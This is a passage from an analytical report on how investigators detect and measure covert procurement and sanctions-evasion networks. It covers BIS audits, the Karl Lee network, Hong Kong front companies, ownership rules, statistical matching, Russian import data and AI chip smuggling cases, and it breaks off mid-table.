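2. In May 2025 its investigators asked the chip designer Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
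3. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
4. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive.
5. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side.

Commerce could not have learned as much without Nvidia's sales records and Singapore's help inspecting the site. The case also somewhat supports the view that agencies now find networks by monitoring data, although the statement includes no details of the monitoring.

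The two departments were answering press reports about their handling of the case, so they had a reason to present it favourably. They responded 17 months after the visit and did not announce any charges.

### European customs data and suppliers' reports to the IAEA

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) can see customs data from all 27 EU countries. This is useful when goods enter the EU through one member state and leave through another, because each national service may see only its own part of the journey. OLAF can investigate but not prosecute, so it passes its findings to national authorities. By January 2024, according to Kurland, BIS had an arrangement to share data with OLAF. BIS had also placed an analyst with Canada's border agency.

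After the Khan network was exposed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up a small unit to analyse nuclear trade. With their governments' agreement, companies can voluntarily tell the unit about suspicious enquiries, including orders they refused. These enquiries leave no customs record, because nothing was shipped.

The IAEA can compare the reports with what a country has declared about its nuclear programme. Several requests for centrifuge-grade steel from a country that says it has no enrichment plant would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. No single manufacturer would see this pattern if the buyer sent each request to a different firm. But the IAEA can't compel companies to report, and a firm may not want anyone to know that a weapons programme contacted it. The agency also publishes little about what the reports have revealed.

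### What auditors found

Recent audits suggest that American agencies often lose leads. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Ninety-nine were still open in its case system, and officials had never carried out 23 of those.

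Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but staff had not processed the results on time. Because of this, they failed to open preliminary investigations in five cases and left the Chinese parties in 13 cases off an internal watch list. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the audit. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check individually.

An earlier report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials found signs of a violation in 38, but staff failed to open a lead for seven of these. Officials could not complete another 94 checks, for example because they couldn't find the company. BIS rules required staff to put those parties on the watch list, which flags them if they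 later appear in a licence application. BIS said adding them should take days.

| When staff added the party to the watch list | Checks from 2022 | Checks from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 |
| After 60–180 days | 0 | 20 |
| After 180–365 days | 0 | 10 |
| After more than a year | 18 | 5 |
| Not at all | 7 | 8 |

The longest delay was 706 days. Staff added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia. The 2023 figures are better, but two-thirds of that year's entries were still late or missing.

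The analysts who choose which companies to visit also had trouble combining data. Their case system can't merge records from different sources, so they searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One analyst looked back 12 months and another five years. Some new analysts lacked the clearance to search certain systems and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared, so they couldn't follow a suspicious telephone number into records that the colleagues had left out.

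Other departments have difficulty getting information from BIS. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined how the Defense, Energy and State Departments help BIS review licence applications. BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer is, but keeps them on a classified website that few officials in the other departments can use. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a licence mainly to start a formal dispute, because BIS then had to share more information.

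The problem can also arise within a single department. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO recommended that the State Department's arms-trade office share relevant information from its watch list with the department's nonproliferation bureau.

### More leads than investigators

Better sharing would also give investigators more work. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and asked for an increase from 299 enforcement positions to 669. Peters (2026), who is in charge of enforcement, had said in February that resources were "spread thin".

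Both were asking for money, and the evidence for a shortage is mixed. According to GAO, enforcement positions grew by 44% between 2013 and 2024, while end-use checks grew by 46% between 2013 and 2023. The number of checks per position therefore stayed roughly the same. The controls on Russia and on advanced chips have probably made each case harder, but BIS had no long-term staffing plan to show how many people it needs. About 9% of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

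More staff would help with the delays that BIS attributes to workload, but would help less with a case system that can't send reminders or combine records. If BIS receives more tips before it fixes those problems, some will probably end up in the same backlog.

### After the UN panel on North Korea

Until it closed in 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea combined leads from different countries, as it did in the Glocom case. It could approach any government on behalf of the Security Council. Its members included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western accusations but gave Russia and China some influence over the text.

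The eleven-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which took over this work outside the UN, has published three main reports:

- The first, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including arms transfers and the training of North Korean troops.
- The second, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and IT workers abroad. It estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.
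- The third, in 2026, was the report on overseas labour mentioned in the first section.

The US government later added $400 million to the theft estimate for 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

These reports contain information that the old panel might have struggled to publish, particularly about Russia. None of them focuses on how North Korea buys parts for its weapons, although the second describes the use of cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and military equipment. The panel's regular reports covered all the sanctions, as well as newly exposed front companies.

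The new team also has less standing with countries outside the group. A government like Malaysia's in the Glocom case has no UN obligation to answer the team's questions. North Korea calls the team's work "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026), but its opinion matters little here because it rejects the UN sanctions themselves. The Security Council's sanctions committee is not an adequate substitute for the team, since it still had no chair at the start of August 2026, according to Security Council Report.

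### The costs of pooling

A shared database is an attractive target for the states whose buyers it describes, because a state that stole the watch list would know which front companies to abandon. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General simulated an attack on BIS's networks, the bureau could not detect or respond to it effectively. FedScoop reported that the testers removed thousands of fictitious personal and business records. BIS had also mishandled classified credentials.

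Pooling can also harm honest companies, because a weak suspicion looks more serious once several agencies have recorded it. Sometimes the company isn't responsible for the suspicion. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a foreign company on its public Unverified List if the company's government does not allow a check within 60 days, so a company could lose sales because its government was slow to arrange a visit. Kurland said that BIS added 31 parties in China for this reason in 2023. The policy did improve access, and BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after announcing it, having had no access for over two years.

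Agencies have both good and bad reasons to guard their sources. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak may endanger an informant. But an agency that shares nothing may never learn that another office has the evidence its case is missing.

Agencies can reduce these problems by sharing identifiers before they share files. In the gauge example, BIS and the customs service could have compared telephone numbers and asked for the full files only after finding a match. This protects most of the information about honest companies and secret sources. But it would miss a network that uses a new telephone number for every purchase. An analyst with all the records in one place might still recognise that network from the goods, the amounts and the timing.

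## Finding a network again after sanctions

Designations are public, so a procurement network learns of one when its suppliers and banks do. The network still needs the goods. It can buy more from its existing partners, buy through a country that does not apply the sanctions, or move a designated company's trade to a successor company. Investigators then have to find the same buyer behind a different name or route, but they start with some idea of what it buys and who works for it.

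### Buying from partners already in place

A sanctioned buyer may not need a new company. KB Navis, which makes a satellite navigation unit found in several Russian missiles, used to buy navigation equipment from a subsidiary in Europe. Trade records examined by Hayes and Conflict Armament Research show that its European purchases stopped immediately after February 2022, while its purchases from a company in China rose significantly. Much of what KB Navis imported already came from China and Hong Kong before it lost its European suppliers.

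KB Navis's own designation can't explain the change, because it came later. Ukraine sanctioned the company in April 2023, the United States in February 2024, and the EU and Britain in November 2024. The broader controls on trade with Russia and European sellers' decisions to leave the market are more likely causes. An analyst who compared the company's imports just before and just after the American designation would have missed most of the change.

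Morion, a Russian company whose oscillators (timing components) are in the Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles, relies on a difference between the US and EU sanctions lists. The United States sanctioned it in October 2024 and the EU in February 2025, but trade data showed it still importing parts later that year. Suppliers in Europe, North America and Asia sent the goods to a company in China, which shipped them on to Russia. The United States had sanctioned this Chinese company but the EU had not, so a European supplier that checked its customer against the EU list would have found no match.

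This kind of rerouting is often easier to detect than a new front company, because the buyer's name stays the same in the import records. KSE (2026) describes evasion of controls on Russia as often "more bland" than spy stories suggest, because Russia needs so many goods. A buyer that needs thousands of parts a month has to use ordinary traders, whose shipments are recorded like any others.

### The Karl Lee network

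For more than fifteen years, the United States has been trying to shut down the network of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman known as Karl Lee. In April 2009 it sanctioned him, and New York prosecutors charged him with misusing American banks to supply Iran's missile and nuclear programmes. They alleged that he had used aliases and shell companies to get around existing sanctions on his main company, LIMMT. Six large American banks had processed the payments, according to King's College London (2013), and the network's invoices looked professional even when they named an invented company.

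When it announced new charges, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Lee's front companies had made more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars by April 2014, worth about $8.5 million in total, or about $52,000 each on average. The authorities also seized more than $6.8 million from the network.

Estimates of the network's size depend on what counts as a company. Iran Watch's *Li Fang Wei*, a profile last updated in 2016, lists eight companies that Lee operated or controlled and 14 more that he allegedly used for payments. Adding LIMMT, Sunny Minerals and a company that prosecutors revealed in 2023 brings the total to 25.

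But several names may belong to one company. The United States designated eight entities connected to Lee in 2014, but King's College London found from Chinese databases that they were apparently only four companies. Two of the names on Iran Watch's list, Sinotech Dalian Carbon and Dalian Zhongchuang Char-White, probably refer to the same graphite factory. Its Chinese name means "Dalian Zhongchuang Carbon", and "Char-White" looks like a word-for-word translation of the Chinese for carbon. The network may therefore have had far fewer than 25 companies, unless there are others that nobody has found.

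Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, followed the network, then in its fourth version, through Chinese court records, company registers, online advertisements and trade data. The registered owners and officers kept changing, but the core people, the main company's Chinese name and the physical assets did not. Foreign banks usually see a Chinese company's English name, which the company can change without altering its Chinese registration. An investigator who searches in Chinese is therefore more likely to recognise the company.

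The court records existed because the network had sued its suppliers. In 2015 and 2016 it asked Chinese courts to make companies complete sales that they had refused over proliferation concerns or after export-control officials intervened. Liu thinks the network may have been trying to recover the money it lost in the American seizure. The lawsuits also helped show that Lee's relatives and associates were working for the network as lawyers, sales representatives and shareholders.

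The network appears to have outlasted Lee's involvement. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes circumstantial evidence that China arrested him in 2019. But American prosecutors allege that an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, used Sinotech Dalian to supply Iran with graphite suitable for missile nozzles between March 2019 and September 2022. Sinotech Dalian had been under American sanctions since 2014, so Qiao allegedly used a front company, Lexing, to receive dollars. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes two payments, of only $6,255 and $8,840.

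The factory was much harder to replace than Lexing. The factory covers 80,000 square metres, and Lee's younger brother owns 76% of the company. Journalists who entered the site in August 2021 found rusted machinery and nobody at work. But a satellite photographed a truck beside the warehouse that October, and company records from 2023 listed at least eight employees. One truck is weak evidence of production, but investigators knew which site to check.

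### Why new companies are cheap

Networks that own no factory can move faster. After the United States designated a North Korean bank in August 2009, the defendants in the Dandong Hongxiang case allegedly began setting up front companies that December, in places that the U.S. Department of Justice says included Hong Kong, England and the British Virgin Islands. A Hong Kong company accused of supporting Iran's missile programme closed in February 2016, a month after its designation. Sayari, a firm that sells company data, found that the Hong Kong company's owner and his associates remained active through related companies.

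Hong Kong is attractive to front companies partly because a company registered there needs no physical office, and its beneficial owner can live elsewhere. A firm known as a company secretary can register the company, prepare its annual filings and provide an address. Honest businesses use these services too, but for a front company they provide a legal identity and an address that an American supplier will find credible.

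The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* shows how replacing companies helped Emily Liu, one of the four Chinese nationals charged in January 2024 with sending American electronics to Iran. The United States sanctioned her and three of her companies in July 2017, and two of them, both in Hong Kong, then closed. But a supplier called Innovia, established that same year with the same company secretary, operated until the United States sanctioned it in October 2025. Liu's brother-in-law set up another company, Micro Device, in 2024, and the United States sanctioned it in October 2025 too. Replacing a company can therefore give a network anywhere from a year or two to about eight more years.

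One response is to restrict the address instead of the company. In June 2024, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024) added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List. Any buyer, intermediary or end user using one of them faces restrictions under US rules on receiving goods, so a network can no longer escape the restrictions by registering a new name at the same address. The policy also gives company secretaries a reason to check their clients, since one bad client can make the address useless to all the others.

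By October 2025, BIS had listed eighteen addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. More than 1,400 companies had used the sixteen it listed in 2024, an average of nearly 90 per address. The policy therefore reaches front companies that nobody has identified, but it also burdens honest companies that use the same agent.

Company secretaries can move too. One that had served suppliers to Iran and Russia left its address within about a month of the listing. Another, Jinzhong, left Room 1605 of the Ho King Commercial Center nine months before BIS listed that room. Jinzhong also resigned as secretary to two clients about a month after the United States sanctioned them, but the sanctions had already publicly identified those clients as a problem.

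The Wisconsin Project argues that BIS should keep listing the new addresses as these agents move. Listing an address would still cover more companies than naming them one at a time. For this to work, BIS would have to list new addresses much faster than it did with Jinzhong. It would also have to watch for owners who replace one agent with another. Jinzhong had taken over from an older company secretary with the same owner and kept its email address.

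### What ownership rules catch

The US Affiliates Rule would restrict many subsidiaries of listed companies without officials having to find and name each one. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) says that without the rule, listed companies could escape the restrictions by creating new companies abroad, and that BIS had spent a lot of effort adding such companies to the list one by one.

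The rule covers any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. It counts indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule also covers D, even though A and B's combined economic share of D is only 25%.

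This would catch a subsidiary on the day it was formed. It would also make the seller responsible for finding out who owns its customer, and a seller that got this wrong could be liable even if it had acted in good faith. If the seller knew that a listed company owned part of the customer but could not find out how much, it would have to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption.

Many successor companies would still fall outside the rule. Suppose BIS lists a businessman's trading company and he then sets up a second one in his own name. The listed company owns no part of the second, so the rule does not cover it unless he is also under the relevant sanctions. A listed owner can keep 49% and let a friend hold the rest. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared board members as a red flag, but neither triggers the rule by itself.

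Nominee owners, who hold shares on paper for someone else, are even harder to deal with. Liu found that Karl Lee had registered shares in the name of a dead woman believed to be his mother. A seller that looked up the company would have seen her name and had no reason to connect it with Lee, who was under sanctions. Lowering the ownership threshold from 50% to 25% would not help, because the real owner's recorded share is zero.

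The rule, issued in September 2025, was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) would have restored the rule automatically after a year, but BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The reason appears to be trade diplomacy. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, citing the latest trade talks. Whether the rule returns in January may therefore depend more on those talks than on how well it would catch successor companies.

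### Matching a new company to an old one

When ownership records don't reveal a successor, investigators look for other things that it shares with the old company. These clues vary greatly in value. A likelihood ratio measures the value of a clue by comparing how common it is among real successors with how common it is among unrelated companies:

*likelihood ratio = share of successors with the clue ÷ share of unrelated companies with the clue*

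All the figures in this example are invented.

| Clue shared with the old company | Successors | Unrelated companies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 30% | 0.05% | 600 |
| Formation agent's address | 35% | 5% | 7 |
| Telephone number | 20% | 0.005% | 4,000 |

The address has the lowest ratio because a formation agent, such as a Hong Kong company secretary, lends it to many clients.

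Suppose an analyst is checking a newly registered electronics trader. Before looking at any clues, the analyst puts the odds that it is the successor at 1 to 10,000. As with the pressure gauges in the previous section, the analyst multiplies these odds by the ratio for each clue, assuming that the clues are independent. A shared director and a shared address give:

*odds = (1/10,000) × 600 × 7 = 0.42*

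*probability = 0.42 ÷ (1 + 0.42) ≈ 30%*

At 30%, the company is worth investigating but is still more likely to be unrelated. If it also has the old company's telephone number, the odds rise to 0.42 × 4,000 = 1,680 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%.

That near-certainty depends on the clues being independent. Suppose the telephone number belongs to the formation agent, which lists it for every client at the address. Any company that shares the address then shares the number, so the number adds no evidence and the probability falls back to 30%.

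Now suppose that the director also works for the agent and sits on the boards of all its clients. The shared director, address and telephone number then show only that both companies used the same agent. The right ratio for all three together is 7, and the probability that the companies are related is only about 0.07%. An analyst who multiplied the three separate ratios would have been almost certain that they were related.

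An analyst can reduce this risk by finding out where each clue came from. For example, the email address that Jinzhong took over from its predecessor could make two of their clients look connected when they had only hired the same family of agents.

The starting odds matter as well. The analyst could check only the new electronics traders that began importing the old company's products within three months of its designation, rather than all new traders. If that raised the starting odds to one successor for every 100 unrelated companies, a matching director and address, treated as independent clues, would bring the odds to 42 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Trade records and company registers are more useful together, as long as the analyst doesn't count the timing again as a separate clue.

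Investigators already use such links. The American research organisation C4ADS (2019) reports that the UN panel on North Korea found a small number of trusted agents abroad running overlapping companies that shared addresses and telephone numbers. WireScreen's *Separate Sanctions, Corporate Connections* (2026) used owners, staff, contact details and email domains to connect two groups of companies that the United States had sanctioned three years apart over Iran. WireScreen sells such data, so it has an interest in finding connections, but others can easily check its method if it publishes the records behind each link.

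### A match that left questions open

A strong match shows that two companies are connected, but not how. In March 2026 the Chinese company Xiamen Victory Technology emailed Iran Watch, a website that monitors Iran's weapons programmes, and offered to sell it engines of the type used in Shahed drones. The company later said that its use of AI to contact potential customers had produced the misdirected email.

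*Victory and Profit* (Caves, 2026) connected Xiamen Victory to Xiamen Limbach, a manufacturer sanctioned in 2024 for selling these engines to Russia. Xiamen Victory's website called it a "key affiliate or partner" of Xiamen Limbach's German sister company and showed a video apparently filmed in Xiamen Limbach's offices. The address on the website belonged to a company founded by a professor whose university team had worked with Xiamen Limbach on aircraft engines.

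The first two clues are not independent because a dealer that wanted to exaggerate its connections could have put both on its website. The address is better evidence because Chinese company records confirm who registered it. Caves concludes that Xiamen Victory was probably acting for Xiamen Limbach or with its permission, but could not establish whether it was a front company or a dealer, or whether it had sold any engines to Iran.

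## Measuring how much detection catches

The detection rate is the share of covert purchases that somebody finds. Agencies can't calculate it because they can count only the purchases they find, not the total. They rely instead on indirect measures such as convictions, seizures and prices, which can change even when the detection rate stays the same.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* lists 232 seizures, 705 detentions, and the convictions of 65 people and companies that resulted from BIS investigations in fiscal year 2025. Not all of the convictions concern covert procurement. One defendant filed false export papers for stolen cars, and others sent guns to Mexico or conspired to distribute heroin and fentanyl.

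Penalties are no better as a measure. BIS cites a rise in administrative penalties from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025 as a sign of stronger enforcement, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software. The other 2025 penalties totaled about $13 million.

Court results also arrive late. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus during the two years that the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General audited, and had closed only seven of them. Such cases generally take four to five years. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so convictions are a skewed sample of the networks agencies know about.

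Seizure counts are more current but just as ambiguous. They can rise because of more smuggling, more inspectors or better tips, and fall because smugglers have given up or found a safer route.

### End-use checks

End-use checks look more promising because each one has a result, but BIS's annual report doesn't include the number that failed. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped.

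Results are more detailed for the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 80% of them favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified, or incomplete. BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of the results were "non-favorable" and that this showed the checks were effective. But most of that 20% were unverified, and an office that officials cannot find may have belonged to a front company or to an honest firm that moved.

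The share of unfavourable results rose from 1% in the first year to 7% in the second. Diversion may have become more common, or officials may have picked better targets. The favourable ratings are uncertain too. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system.

These failure rates don't generalize to all exports, because BIS picks shipments that already look risky. In fiscal year 2024, it selected only 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, or roughly one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. BIS reasonably objects to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, since most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many of the rest are harmless. But it also rejected the auditors' recommendation to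 work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would encourage rushed visits.

The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of military equipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the programme closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases), which is suspicious but doesn't prove diversion. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but only about 4% of the year's new checks were there, so a few cases could explain the change.

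### The false-alarm problem

Covert orders are probably rare, which makes them hard to find and even harder to count. Suppose that 100 out of a million orders are covert, and that a screening program catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. That is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Officials would need about five and a half years to visit every flagged buyer at the rate BIS carried out end-use checks in fiscal year 2025.

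A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Orders to investigate | Covert orders found | Honest orders flagged | Share of flagged orders that are covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Flagged by both checks | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Flagged by either check | 96 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Investigating only orders that fail both checks removes 99% of the false alarms but misses 16 more covert orders. Investigating every order that fails either check catches nearly all the covert ones but produces almost 20,000 false alarms.

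As with the shared clues in the previous section, a second check helps less when it overlaps with the first. Suppose the first check flags new companies and the second flags companies without a website, which many honest new companies don't have yet. If 20% of the honest buyers that fail the first check also fail the second, about 2,000 false alarms remain, and only 3% of the flagged orders are covert.

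An analyst can also learn very little about the number of covert orders from the number of alarms. Suppose the program's false-alarm rate is 1.02%, but the analyst believes it is 1%. The program will produce about 200 more false alarms than the analyst expects. The analyst will attribute them to covert orders and estimate that there are about 353 covert orders when there are only 100.

Inspecting a random sample would avoid this problem, but the sample would have to be enormous. If BIS chose 1,840 of the million orders at random, it would find 0.18 covert ones on average, so it would most likely find none. Random checks are more practical within a narrow group. If one in 100 shipments of high-priority chips to a particular trading hub were covert, the same number of checks should find about 18.

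### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation could in principle estimate the number of front companies:

*estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both lists*

Suppose one government lists 200 front companies, another lists 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The first government has found 30 of the second's 150 companies, or 20%. If its 200 companies are also 20% of all front companies, the total is 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different companies, so about 680 would be on neither.

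The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a company's chance of being on the other. Sanctions lists break this assumption because governments copy from each other. If the second government adds 50 names from the first one's list, its own list grows to 200 and the overlap to 80. The estimated total falls from 1,000 to 500, and the number unseen from 680 to 180, although nobody has found a new company.

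Other problems affect the estimate as well:

- Large, careless companies are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Companies that neither government could ever detect don't affect the overlap at all.
- Front companies close and reopen under new names. If one list is older, some of its companies will have disappeared before the second government could find them, which makes the estimate too high.
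- One company may appear under two English names, as happened with Karl Lee's graphite factory. An analyst who misses the match will also overestimate the total.
- Governments leave known companies off their lists for diplomatic or legal reasons, so a missing name doesn't show that a government failed to find the company.

Because some of these errors raise the result and others lower it, an analyst can't treat it as a minimum. Two lists from unrelated evidence would be better, such as intermediaries identified from parts in wreckage and companies named in bank reports. These lists would still not be fully independent, since a company that pays in yuan could easily appear on the first but would rarely appear on the second.

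### Counting the goods that still arrive

Researchers can measure what the buyer imports instead of counting networks. Russia is the best case because it buys on a large scale and its trading partners publish data.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up other countries' reported exports to Russia of the 50 types of goods on the common high-priority list. The total value fell by more than half after the 2022 invasion and has not returned to its pre-war level. China's share rose from about 25–30% to 75–85%. Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts were the only category whose imports rose.

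The true fall is probably smaller. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) explain in an earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the United Arab Emirates, the source of about 5% of these goods in 2023, reports no product-level data. A comparison with detailed Russian customs records also suggested that other countries, particularly China and Hong Kong, underreport their sales.

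*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses better data, drawn from Russian customs records of individual imports from 2016 to 2023. The records include brand names, which identify a Western product even if a Chinese factory made it and a Hong Kong trader sold it. The paper compares Western brands with brands from countries that had not imposed sanctions, before and after March 2022, and sanctioned goods with other goods. This helps to separate the effect of sanctions from general changes in Russian demand.

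Direct sales of Western brands fell by around 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through intermediaries in other countries made up for about a fifth of the loss. Russian buyers replaced another 23–40% with other brands of the same type of product. Roughly half of the lost trade therefore had no visible replacement.

The records don't systematically cover goods that enter Russia from its customs-union partners, such as Kazakhstan. In a later paper, *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the abnormal rise in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan consisted of goods that were supposed to cross Russia but never reached the other side. This gap in the records may matter less for weapons parts, because Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale diversion of high-priority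 goods through the customs union.

*Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Between 2021 and 2023, countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced Russia's lost imports for 73% of high-priority products. This is a percentage of product codes, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as computer processors. Russia could replace most products on the list and still lose much of its total supply.

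But Emlinger and Lefebvre also write that the dollar value of Russia's high-priority imports increased, which contradicts the other estimate. That estimate relies on incomplete data, which may explain part of the difference.

### The extra price

Dollar values can also mislead because Russia pays more than it used to. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports that the value of Chinese ball bearings sent to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per bearing doubled. An analyst looking only at value would have thought Russia was getting more bearings.

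These figures come from Korhonen and Simola's (2025) study of other countries' exports to Russia, *From sanctions to price surges*. It is one of four studies whose estimates vary widely, mainly because the studies compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Price changes for Western brands and for other brands of the same product | About 25% extra increase for Western brands |
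| Korhonen and Simola | Prices of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia in 2021 and 2024 | 87% increase |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Prices of high-priority goods in Russia and other destinations, before and after the invasion | 122% increase |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Prices that Russia and China's other customers pay for Chinese high-priority goods | About 300% premium in 2025, or four times the price |

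The 87% increase compares with 9% for a control group, but the two sources describe that group differently. Ma describes it as other countries' exports to Russia, while The Moscow Times (2025) describes it as similar goods shipped to other countries.

The 300% premium is the least reliable guide to the cost of evasion. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products. Across all suppliers, Russia has paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on the method and make no claim about what caused the premium.

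A higher price doesn't necessarily reflect a greater risk of detection. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to sellers taking larger profits after Western competitors left. Chinese firms selling openly could charge more for that reason even if nobody were looking for covert networks. The 25% estimate is the closest measure of the cost of using intermediaries, because it compares brands of the same product in the same month.

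### Two readings of the record

The pessimistic reading is that detection fails, judging by the goods that still arrive. Investigators keep finding recently made Western parts in Russian weapons, and the high replacement rate for high-priority products also supports this reading. SUERF's *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that evasion has weakened the sanctions.

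However, goods can keep arriving even when suppliers stop most covert orders. Suppose suppliers detect and refuse 60% of these orders, and a buyer can try up to five suppliers. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the buyer gets the part 92% of the time. The more often a buyer can try again, the less can be inferred about the detection rate from a successful purchase. This is another reason for agencies to share information about refused orders.

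The fall in imports and the higher prices support the optimistic view that detection works by making purchases slower and more expensive. But much of the fall came in the first months after the invasion, when Western companies stopped selling openly to Russia. This early fall shows that export controls and company withdrawals reduced trade, not that anyone was finding covert networks.

Indian exports to Russia provide more direct evidence that enforcement matters. Monthly exports of one group of high-priority goods, mainly electronic components, rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. Risinger and colleagues report that the US Treasury had allegedly warned Indian banks about such trade in July. By September, exports had fallen to $7 million. Orders already under way could explain the delay of a month or two, though one sharp fall could have other causes.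 The warning was backed by a December 2023 order that authorised US sanctions on foreign banks that help Russia's arms industry. That order did not immediately raise the premium Russia paid China.

The argument about cost is also weaker for a small weapons programme than for a country at war. The 300 pressure gauges in the earlier example cost $96,000. At four times the price they would cost $384,000, which a government building an enrichment plant would probably still pay. Delay could hurt such a programme much more, but none of these trade studies measures it. The date marks on recovered parts, such as the three-month-old converter in the Shahed drone, suggest that delays can be short.

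## Controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, whereas many can make pressure gauges and bearings. An AI-run buyer would need computing power to operate, so this chokepoint in the supply of chips would be especially useful to investigators. But the buyer could rent time on somebody else's chips instead of buying its own, and renting leaves no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

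### Few makers, many resellers

No workshop could make an advanced AI chip, whereas the Khan network could have ordinary workshops make many of the million or so parts in Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and three companies make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A new AI chip typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with $320 for each gauge in the earlier example, so a seller can justify spending more time checking each customer.

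Supply is much less concentrated after the chips leave the factory. Server makers build them into machines, which pass through distributors and resellers in many countries. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers with American AI chips to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government.

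Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds this case to three earlier ones.

| Case | Amount counted | What the amount measures | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida (November 2025) | $3.89 million | Wire transfers from Chinese accounts | 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand |
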